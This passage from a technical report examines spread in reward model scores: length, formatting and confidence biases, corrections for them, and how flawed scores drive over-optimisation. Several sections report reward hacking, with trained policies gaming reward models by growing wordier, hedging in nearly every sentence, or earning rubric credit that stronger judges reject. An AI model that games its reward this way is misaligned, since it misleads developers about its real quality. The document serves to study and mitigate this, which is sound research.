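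The same limitation applies when a model ranks every pair correctly but gives the same margin to agreed and contested pairs. Suppose people prefer the better response 95% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% of the time in the rest, and the model gives every pair a margin of 2. With the best temperature, the predicted preference rate is 77.5% for every pair, which is too low for the agreed pairs and too high for the contested ones.

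Park and colleagues ran into this problem with temperature scaling and two more flexible adjustments of the scores. These often helped with weak policies, whose success the reward model consistently overestimated, but typically failed on AIME. Retraining the reward model's output layer worked better because the retrained layer could use the content of the question and the partial solution. For one policy, this reduced the ECE on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07. For the weakest policy, the ECE was 0.004, but that policy solved under 1% of the problems, so a constant prediction near zero would do about as well.

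To find confident errors, an evaluator needs to compare score gaps with people's choices within specific groups of pairs, such as pairs where the favoured response is much longer.

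## How much of the spread comes from length and style?

In three early reward models, length explained roughly 30% to 52% of the variance in scores among responses to the same prompt. In four newer models it explains less than 2%, although large changes in length can still distort their scores. Formatting, a confident tone and the style of particular language models also affect scores.

### How reward models learn to prefer length

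In training data, the preferred response is often the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found this in 55.7% of pairs in a dataset of web questions, 59.6% in one of technical answers, and 63.1% in one of synthetic conversations. The reward models they trained on these data relied on length far more than these modest imbalances would suggest. Among eight responses to the same prompt, score correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

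Researchers tracked reward models' margins on each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Most large positive margins were on pairs where the preferred response was longer. When the models scored the rejected response much higher, it was nearly always the longer one. A large margin in these models was therefore often a sign that one response was longer.

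Length is also easy for a network to represent. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of five reward models to tell verbose answers from concise ones. For the four newer models, it separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.996. Preference training probably has to do little more than weight a feature the network already represents.

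Scoring longer responses higher adds spread but no random error, because each response's length is fixed. If a reward model adds 1 point per 100 words and the lengths of the responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 150 words, length alone adds 2.25 to the variance of the scores.

### Measuring the share that length explains

An evaluator can measure this share with a regression. For every response, subtract the prompt's average score from the score and the prompt's average length from the length, then fit one line through all the data:

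score − average score = slope × (length − average length) + residual

The share of within-prompt variance that length explains is 1 minus the ratio of the residual variance to the variance of the centred scores. For a straight-line fit, this equals the squared correlation. If the relation is curved, the logarithm of length may fit better. The evaluator then recalculates the spread and the ranking accuracy using the residuals instead of the scores.

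Here are two invented reward models whose scores have the same variance. Quality and length are uncorrelated in the sample, and all the parts of the score are normally distributed.

| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Variance from length | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Variance from error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total variance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Share explained by length | 5% | 70% |
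| Ranking accuracy | 83% | 60% |
| Variance of residuals | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Ranking accuracy of residuals | 85% | 70% |

The raw variances are identical, but the residual variances differ by a factor of three. Removing the effect of length improves W's accuracy by 10 percentage points. W is still the worse model, because quality accounts for only a third of its remaining variance.

### Length bias in recent reward models

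Squaring Singhal and colleagues' correlations gives 52%, 30% and 45% of the variance. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models and an older one based on DeBERTa. They measured correlations within each prompt's 64 responses on AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). They also measured them across all RewardBench 2 responses pooled together.

| Reward model | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K | All RewardBench 2 responses |
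|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

For the four newer models, the squared within-prompt correlations between score and length are at most 1.8% on AlpacaEval and 0.1% on GSM8K. For the DeBERTa model, they are 2.8% and 8.8%. These figures are lower bounds, because positive and negative correlations on different prompts can cancel when averaged. Still, the newer models clearly depend much less on length than those of 2023. The developers of the newer models curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers.

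The last column would give a very different impression. It includes differences between prompts, and some kinds of prompt may get both longer answers and higher scores. RewardBench 2 also contains responses from many language models, which probably differ more in length than samples from one policy. The within-prompt figures are the ones that matter for best-of-N selection or policy-gradient training.

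### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it includes a missing step or a necessary warning, and the regression can't separate this effect from bias. Suppose that quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and that a reward model's scores don't directly depend on length, with a variance of 3 from quality and 1 from error. Length still accounts for 19% of the variance in scores, because longer answers tend to be better. Replacing the scores with the residuals lowers the model's accuracy from 83% to 76%, because it removes part of the quality signal.

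One remedy is to add a measure of quality, such as human ratings, to the regression alongside length. The reward model in this example ignores length, so with a perfect measure the slope for length would be zero. Real ratings contain error, so the regression attributes some of the quality they miss to length. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, a one-standard-deviation increase in length would appear to have 18% of the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in true quality.

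An evaluator can also control for length with matched-length pairs, which don't require fitting a line. The evaluator keeps only pairs of responses to the same prompt that have nearly the same length, then checks how often the better one scores higher. This shows whether a model can judge quality when it can't rely on length. But it discards pairs in which one response is better because it is more complete, and the remaining pairs may still differ in other features, such as formatting.

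Matching also fails when the two sets of answers overlap little in length. Singhal and colleagues compared a policy's answers before and after training by grouping them into 20-token length ranges. On the web questions, the average score rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the original ones, so the second figure comes from a small part of the data. When a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share of the gain not due to length rose from 2% to 15%.

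The most direct test is to change a response's length without changing its content. For each GSM8K problem, Fein and colleagues compared a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477). A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. The DeBERTa model did little better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually preferred it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was verbose.

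The newer models' correlations with length on GSM8K were close to zero, so the regression would have missed this fall in score. Ordinary samples probably contain few answers that are almost three times the usual length. Edits can test such cases, but if the rewriting added repetition or mistakes, some of the fall was deserved.

Zang and colleagues' effect size can summarise the results of such edits. It is the average fall in implied confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so an average of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10 give 0.5. They test whether chance could explain the average by comparing it with averages obtained after randomly reversing the signs of the individual falls. A small fall that is almost the same for every pair would produce a large effect size, so evaluators should also report the average fall.

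### Formatting, confident tone and familiar style

The same methods work for other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures the fraction of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. An evaluator could add all of these to the within-prompt regression. Long answers tend to have more paragraphs and more bold text, so the features' individual shares of the spread overlap and can't simply be added up. RM-Bench also varies length and Markdown together, so the drop in accuracy from its easy to its hard comparisons measures their combined effect.

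A confident tone can affect scores as much as content does. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct, hedged incorrect and direct incorrect ones. All five reward models instead scored direct incorrect answers above hedged incorrect ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

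The researchers then took the average difference in activations between hedged and direct answers and removed that direction from each model's final activations before scoring. For one of the three Skywork models, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, but accuracy on the benchmark changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for each of the three. About three quarters of that model's average gap was therefore unnecessary for ranking the responses. Hedging may not have caused all of it, since the same direction may also have carried information about quality that the model represents elsewhere.

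Reward models can also favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured the probability each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the other nine. On average, this relative probability explained about 1% of the variance in the ranks of the scores. The largest effect, about 14%, was the smallest Skywork model's preference for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All five reward models shared this preference to some degree. Some of it may reflect better responses, because the analysis doesn't control for quality.

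### How much of the spread follows human ratings?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski directly estimated how much within-prompt spread follows human judgement. They used HelpSteer2 responses that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Together, the five ratings explained 31% to 42% of the within-prompt variance in six reward models' scores.

Bias explains at most part of the remaining 0.58 to 0.69, because human ratings also contain error. The average of three raters had a reliability of about 0.71 on these data. A rough correction, which treats the five ratings as one measure and divides by 0.71, would raise the explained share to between 0.44 and 0.59. The rest may include qualities that the five ratings don't capture, differences in taste between these raters and the people who supplied the training preferences, sensitivity to length and style, and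 errors that became fixed during training. Instability probably contributes little, because rewording the prompt accounted for at most 5% of the total variance in scores.

The explained part isn't all quality either. Verbosity is one of the five ratings, so a reward model's preference for long answers can count as explained variance. At least two of the six models were also trained on HelpSteer2, which may have brought their scores closer to its raters' judgements. The figure shows that a large part of the spread comes from something other than these ratings, but not how much of that part is harmful.

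### Corrections for length

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. They also tried adding pairs in which the preferred response answers the prompt and the rejected one is a random response to another prompt, which teaches the model to check relevance.

| Training data | Accuracy (standard / balanced / random pairs added) | Correlation with length (standard / balanced / random pairs added) |
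|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 61.5% / 52.6% / 62.5% | 0.72 / −0.13 / 0.35 |
| Technical answers | 70% / 61.9% / 72.6% | 0.55 / −0.09 / 0.37 |
| Synthetic conversations | 80% / 73.1% / 80% | 0.67 / 0.62 / 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy in all three cases, and for the conversations it barely reduced the correlation with length. Balancing leaves less training data and, if the test pairs also favour longer responses, removes a clue that helps on the test. Adding random pairs reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy, so at least some of the length bias was unnecessary for predicting preferences. On the web questions, the share of variance explained by length fell from about 52% to 12%.

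Other methods correct the scores of a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues compared two of them. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length over many prompts and subtracts that trend. The other removes the direction in the activations that distinguishes long answers from short ones. On AlpacaEval, Huang's method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation for the smallest Skywork model went from 0.09 to −0.23. On GSM8K, the method lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

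Removing the direction worked better. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.08 to 0.01 on GSM8K. Average best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved by 3.6 points. The other four models had little length bias to remove on these problems, and their accuracy hardly changed.

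The same technique worked less well on stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured how well the label the reward model preferred correlated with its ability to answer correctly. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. Confidence is sometimes justified, and for the second model the correction evidently removed a partly valid signal.

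### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A correction can also push a policy towards a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain this with a simple model in which the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality. The policy's responses are normally distributed, and training carries the usual penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting policy. Removing length from the reward changes the policy's average level of any other feature by:

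change = −Cov(length, feature) / β

The covariance is calculated over the starting policy's responses. If β is 1 and confident answers tend to be shorter, with a covariance of −0.5, removing length raises average confidence by 0.5. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5, quality falls by 0.5. A fixed benchmark uses other responses, so it can't show these covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction can have identical results on such a benchmark but improve one policy and harm another, even if the benchmark measures true quality perfectly.

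One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

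Policies trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the harm. The experiment doesn't establish how. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation shifted from length to confidence, which fits the evidence that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But hedges take up words, so the penalty discourages them directly, and shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. Subtracting a fixed amount per token is also cruder than removing only the part of a score that length explains.

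Length may also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour such responses, although agreement with users didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

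Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve reported better responses from the resulting policy but didn't track a stated set of other features. The survey's standard is demanding, and a correction that improves answers overall may be worthwhile even if it makes them slightly too confident. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

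They also recommend reporting the scores' standard deviation before and after a correction. Removing length from Model W's scores would reduce their standard deviation from 2 to 1.1. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the quality, error and any uncorrected bias left in the scores would have almost twice the influence on the policy.

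## Does extra spread make reward hacking worse?

Extra spread makes reward hacking worse when it comes from errors in the scores, and less severe when it reflects real differences in quality. Best-of-N selection and policy training both favour high-scoring responses, and when errors are larger, more of those responses have high scores because of an error.

Reward hacking often appears as over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

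For best-of-N selection with up to 60,000 responses per prompt, the gain in true quality followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced over-optimisation. In PPO training, penalising drift from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

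### Over-optimisation in 2025 and 2026

The problem persists with newer kinds of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on rubric points awarded by one language model and checked those awards with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training judges they used, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, agreed on 92% of each.

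With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked which criteria the policy had just started to earn credit for. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

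A stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. Evaluators who used the rubric still preferred the trained policy's responses, while evaluators without it preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's responses covered more points but were less factually correct and less concise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, they prove that:

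gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. The spread of the reward model's scores doesn't appear in the bound, so stretching the scores can't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak in true quality grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. The tests covered best-of-N selection and an idealised mathematical model of reinforcement learning, but didn't include training any policies.

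*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which optimising against a reward model with errors could make quality rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### Choosing the best of 16

To see how random error affects selection, suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, and quality has a variance of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

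If the error also has a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's average score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality accounts for half the variance and therefore half that score, or 1.25. If the error has a variance of 3, the winner's average score rises to 3.53, but quality accounts for only a quarter of it, or 0.88.

| Reward model | Score variance | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
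|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Error variance 1 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Error variance 3 | 4 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| Error variance 1, steeper slope | 4 | 3.53 | 1.53 |

The reward model in the last row multiplies quality by 1.73 before adding the error. Its scores have the same variance as those in the row above, and its winners have the same average score, but their average quality is 73% higher. The winners' average quality is 1.77 times the correlation between score and quality, so the variance of the scores affects it only through that correlation.

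Even with an error variance of 3, a larger N still helps. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would have an average quality of 1.62. Independent normal errors reduce the quality gained from selection but never turn the gain into a loss. Gao and colleagues note that quality fell in their experiments, so something other than such errors must have caused the decline.

They think the main cause was that optimisation produced responses unlike those in the training data. They give length as an example. Suppose a reward model scores only length, so that a response x standard deviations longer than average scores x, while its true quality is x − x²/4. If lengths are normally distributed, score and quality have a correlation of 0.94 across the starting policy's responses. But quality peaks at x = 2, returns to 0 at x = 4 and reaches −3 at x = 6. A policy that learns to write ever longer answers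 passes through all these points while its score keeps rising. Measuring the spread or accuracy of the scores before training would not reveal this problem.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are more likely in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score without improving quality, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

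A policy can raise its average error by giving a few responses with enormous errors. If a fraction 1/t of its responses have errors above t, the average error rises by at least 1. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for standard normal errors and for errors that exceed t with probability 1/t³.

| Size of error, t | Share of responses | Divergence, normal errors | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors |
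|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 |

With normal errors, the policy gains more from shifting all its responses slightly than from producing a few with very large errors. The shift raises the average error by 1 at a divergence of 0.5. With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can get the same increase from a few responses with very large errors, and the rarer and larger those errors are, the less divergence it needs. A penalty on divergence therefore doesn't prevent them. If the errors are independent of quality, these rare responses are of average quality, and the policy as a whole is no better than before.

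Variance is a poor guide to the risk of reward hacking. In the example, the heavy-tailed errors have a variance of 0.75 and the normal errors have a variance of 1, so the reward model that is easier to exploit would have the narrower spread.

Stricter selection has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses keeps rising.

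The two reward models tested mostly seemed to have light-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama model were roughly normal. The best token sequence found in a search for very high scores was so improbable that outputting it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But both reward models are old, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

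Light tails aren't enough to prevent reward hacking if the errors depend on quality, as they probably do in practice. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about all responses except those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on these mediocre responses are normal with a mean of 0 and, let's say, a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre response, because the best of these need an error only 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, while an accurately scored response would need quality 10 standard deviations above average. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected responses approaches only 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best mediocre responses need the smallest errors and so come to dominate.) All the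 harmful spread in this example is among responses of similar quality.

One remedy is to bound the scores, which rules out enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that the bound can itself misrepresent the goal. With capped rewards, a trading program would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues separate helpful from harmful spread by looking at two kinds of response pair. For a tolerance ε, below which a gap counts as a tie, they define:

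discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

They call a reward model with low specificity oversensitive. Most benchmarks measure only discriminative ability with a tolerance of zero, because every pair contains a better and a worse response.

The Wimbledon example has six correct answers and two incorrect ones, which make 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scores the correct answer clearly higher in 10 of these pairs, so its discriminative ability is 83.3%. Its specificity is only 25% because its scores for the correct answers vary so much. ArmoRM scores on a much smaller scale, so its tolerance is set at 0.008. Its discriminative ability is 58.3% and its specificity is 18.7%.

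A reward model can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose poor answers' scores are spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and good answers' scores uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer outscores every poor one. But if scores within 0.1 of each other count as tied, two equally good answers tie only 19% of the time, and their scores can differ by almost 1, the average gap between good and poor answers.

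This becomes more of a problem as the policy improves:

| Share of good answers | Score variance | Part due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.243 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.131 | 36% |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0% |

Once every answer is good, all the remaining spread is harmful, even though the reward model still ranks the answers perfectly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores that spread to full size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the reward, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

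The noise in that proof is random and would partly average out over many samples, unlike a reward model's fixed preferences among equally good answers.

### Merging scores that are too close

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, treating all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They put each prompt's scores on a common scale and counted gaps of up to 0.10 as ties. Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%.

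The proposed remedy, reward clustering, merges similar scores into groups. The method scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units (Monte Carlo dropout), and uses the variation between the four scores to estimate the model's uncertainty. It then calculates the probability that two responses' scores lie within a chosen distance of each other, and groups responses only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Finally, it replaces the scores with the groups' ranks, such as 1, 2 and 3.

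| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after | Specificity, before → after | Standard accuracy on Ties, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four models, but specificity improved only modestly for the two Skywork models. Standard accuracy fell sharply because it requires every correct answer to a prompt to outscore every incorrect one. If even one incorrect answer falls in the same group as a correct one, the prompt counts as a failure.

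In the theory, merging scores has a cost when the errors are large enough for good and poor answers to overlap. When the errors are bounded, as in the earlier example, a threshold at 0.5 removes all the harmful spread and loses nothing. With normally distributed errors, the two groups overlap. Suppose good answers score two standard deviations higher than poor ones on average. The original scores order 92% of good–poor pairs correctly and 8% wrongly. After a split at the midpoint, 71% are correct, 27% are tied and 2.5% are wrong. Merging removes most of the wrong orderings, but it removes many more correct ones.

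The method also needs tuning for each reward model. The allowed distance, chosen using 13 handwritten prompts, was 10 points for the Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Varying the number of dropout samples from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, so the fixed distance may account for most of the method's effect. Dropout also can't identify a bias that remains when some units are switched off. If a reward model consistently scores long answers 20 points higher, those answers will stay in a separate group.

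### A planted preference for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether clustering limits reward hacking by building reward models with a known flaw. They sampled responses to prompts with checkable instructions, then sorted the responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most of the training pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one with the same tone. In the other 10% or 20%, the two responses were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged.

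They then trained policies on the resulting reward models, three times for each setting. With the original scores, the policies first became better at following instructions and then got worse. The decline was larger with 20% hedging pairs, where the policy began to put "possibly" into almost every sentence. One policy answered a riddle with a reasonable guess at step 32, but by step 112 its answer was mostly qualifications. With clustered scores, the policy hedged a little more than at the start of training but kept its ability to follow instructions.

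Clipping extreme scores, a simpler way to limit spread, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Narrowing the range of scores doesn't help if it removes more of the quality signal than of the bias.

A similar bias can arise without anyone planting it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning against a proxy for quality. The model became wordier, cited more sources and stopped committing to conclusions. Its proxy score rose while its accuracy fell. The test had only 84 questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

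### Training on merged scores

The more realistic test used the four reward models without a planted flaw. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from ordinary conversations, and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. They ran each setting three times, with both a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With four reward models, three tests and two penalties, there were 24 comparisons. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged.

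The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show what lies behind these counts. The policy scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, original → clustered | Strong penalty, original → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

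"Unchanged" understates the fall from 51.6% to 33.4%. One of the three runs with clustered scores failed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. That run raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points, so the difference was not counted as a change. The paper also reports the same failure with the original scores. With three runs per setting, the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss.

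Clustering helped most where the original scores did the most damage. Training on ArmoRM's scores severely reduced the policy's math performance, and clustering recovered most of the loss, though the policy still ended below its starting point. For GRM, strengthening the penalty helped more than clustering did. It raised the result from 39.5% to 48.5%, and clustering then added only half a percentage point. A developer who already uses a strong penalty and a good reward model may gain little from clustering.

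All of these results come from one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO, which enlarges small score gaps. Oversensitivity is probably less harmful under algorithms that don't. The theory also assumes that quality comes in a few distinct levels, that scores rise linearly with it, and that errors are equally large at every level. If people can detect very fine differences between essays, few pairs are equal in quality, and clustering mostly discards information.

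### When to remove spread and when to keep it

Merging scores doesn't always help, even when the scores contain a lot of error. When errors are independent and normal, the response with the top score still has the highest expected quality. If the system in the best-of-16 example merges the four highest scores and picks among them at random, the winner's score averages 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the top score alone. The winner's expected quality therefore falls by about a third, from 0.88 to 0.60 when the error variance is 3.

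Merging the highest scores with those just below them protects quality when the highest are less trustworthy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates this case with a reward model that is accurate except at the top of its range. Under best-of-N selection, true quality eventually falls as N grows. A softer rule, which favours high scores but doesn't always pick the highest, reduces the damage. If the reward model is wrong only about the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned soft rule gives about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reaches about 50.

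Accuracy at the top also matters most in policy training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), where β is the penalty strength. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the original top tenth and under 1% from the bottom half. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly performed almost as well as possible at moderate levels of optimisation. When a reward model reversed the order of the top responses, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

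This is a reason to want more spread among the best responses, provided the spread is accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested it by asking a language model to find differences between two strong answers and add them to a rubric as new criteria. On medical prompts, policies trained on the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, one pair of great answers to 26.5%, and four diverse pairs of great answers to 34.4%. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

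Their theory leaves out oversensitivity, so it doesn't conflict with Viswanathan and colleagues'. It treats the score as a function of true quality, which means equally good responses always get equal scores. Real reward models don't behave this way. Christian and colleagues found that their ten reward models separated high-scoring one-word answers more finely than low-scoring ones. Distinctions among high-scoring answers are the most useful when correct, but also the most harmful when wrong.

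The harm from merging scores is clearest when every response in a group ends up with the same score, because GRPO then gets no training signal from the prompt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines groups in which every response is correct and restores a signal by adding artificial responses with a reward of 0. Adding one to a group of eight gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives 0.97. But larger advantages didn't lead to better performance, so the amount of spread was a poor target even when the researchers could set it directly.

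Developers can also reduce the influence of small score gaps without erasing them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of each group's. A group's weight in training is then proportional to its share of the batch's variance, so near-ties have little effect but keep their order. Neither change helps when a bias produces large gaps.

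Whether merging is worthwhile therefore depends on how accurately the reward model ranks the responses that would be merged. A developer could test this by asking people to compare pairs of high-scoring responses from the current policy. If people prefer the higher-scoring response about half the time, merging loses almost no information and removes a preference that the policy might otherwise learn. If they prefer it 65% of the time, merging discards useful information. The answer can change during training, because the policy's best responses at step 1,000 may differ from one another in ways that the reward model has never learned to judge.

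## Does spread between prompts say anything about quality?

A reward model that gives every response to a prompt the same score can still produce widely varying scores across a dataset, because the score differs from one prompt to another. This spread between prompts is useless for choosing among responses to one prompt, but it can help a developer keep the best responses from a large dataset.

### What pairwise training leaves open

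The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the margin between two scores, so preference pairs can't detect a constant, c, added to every score for one prompt:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

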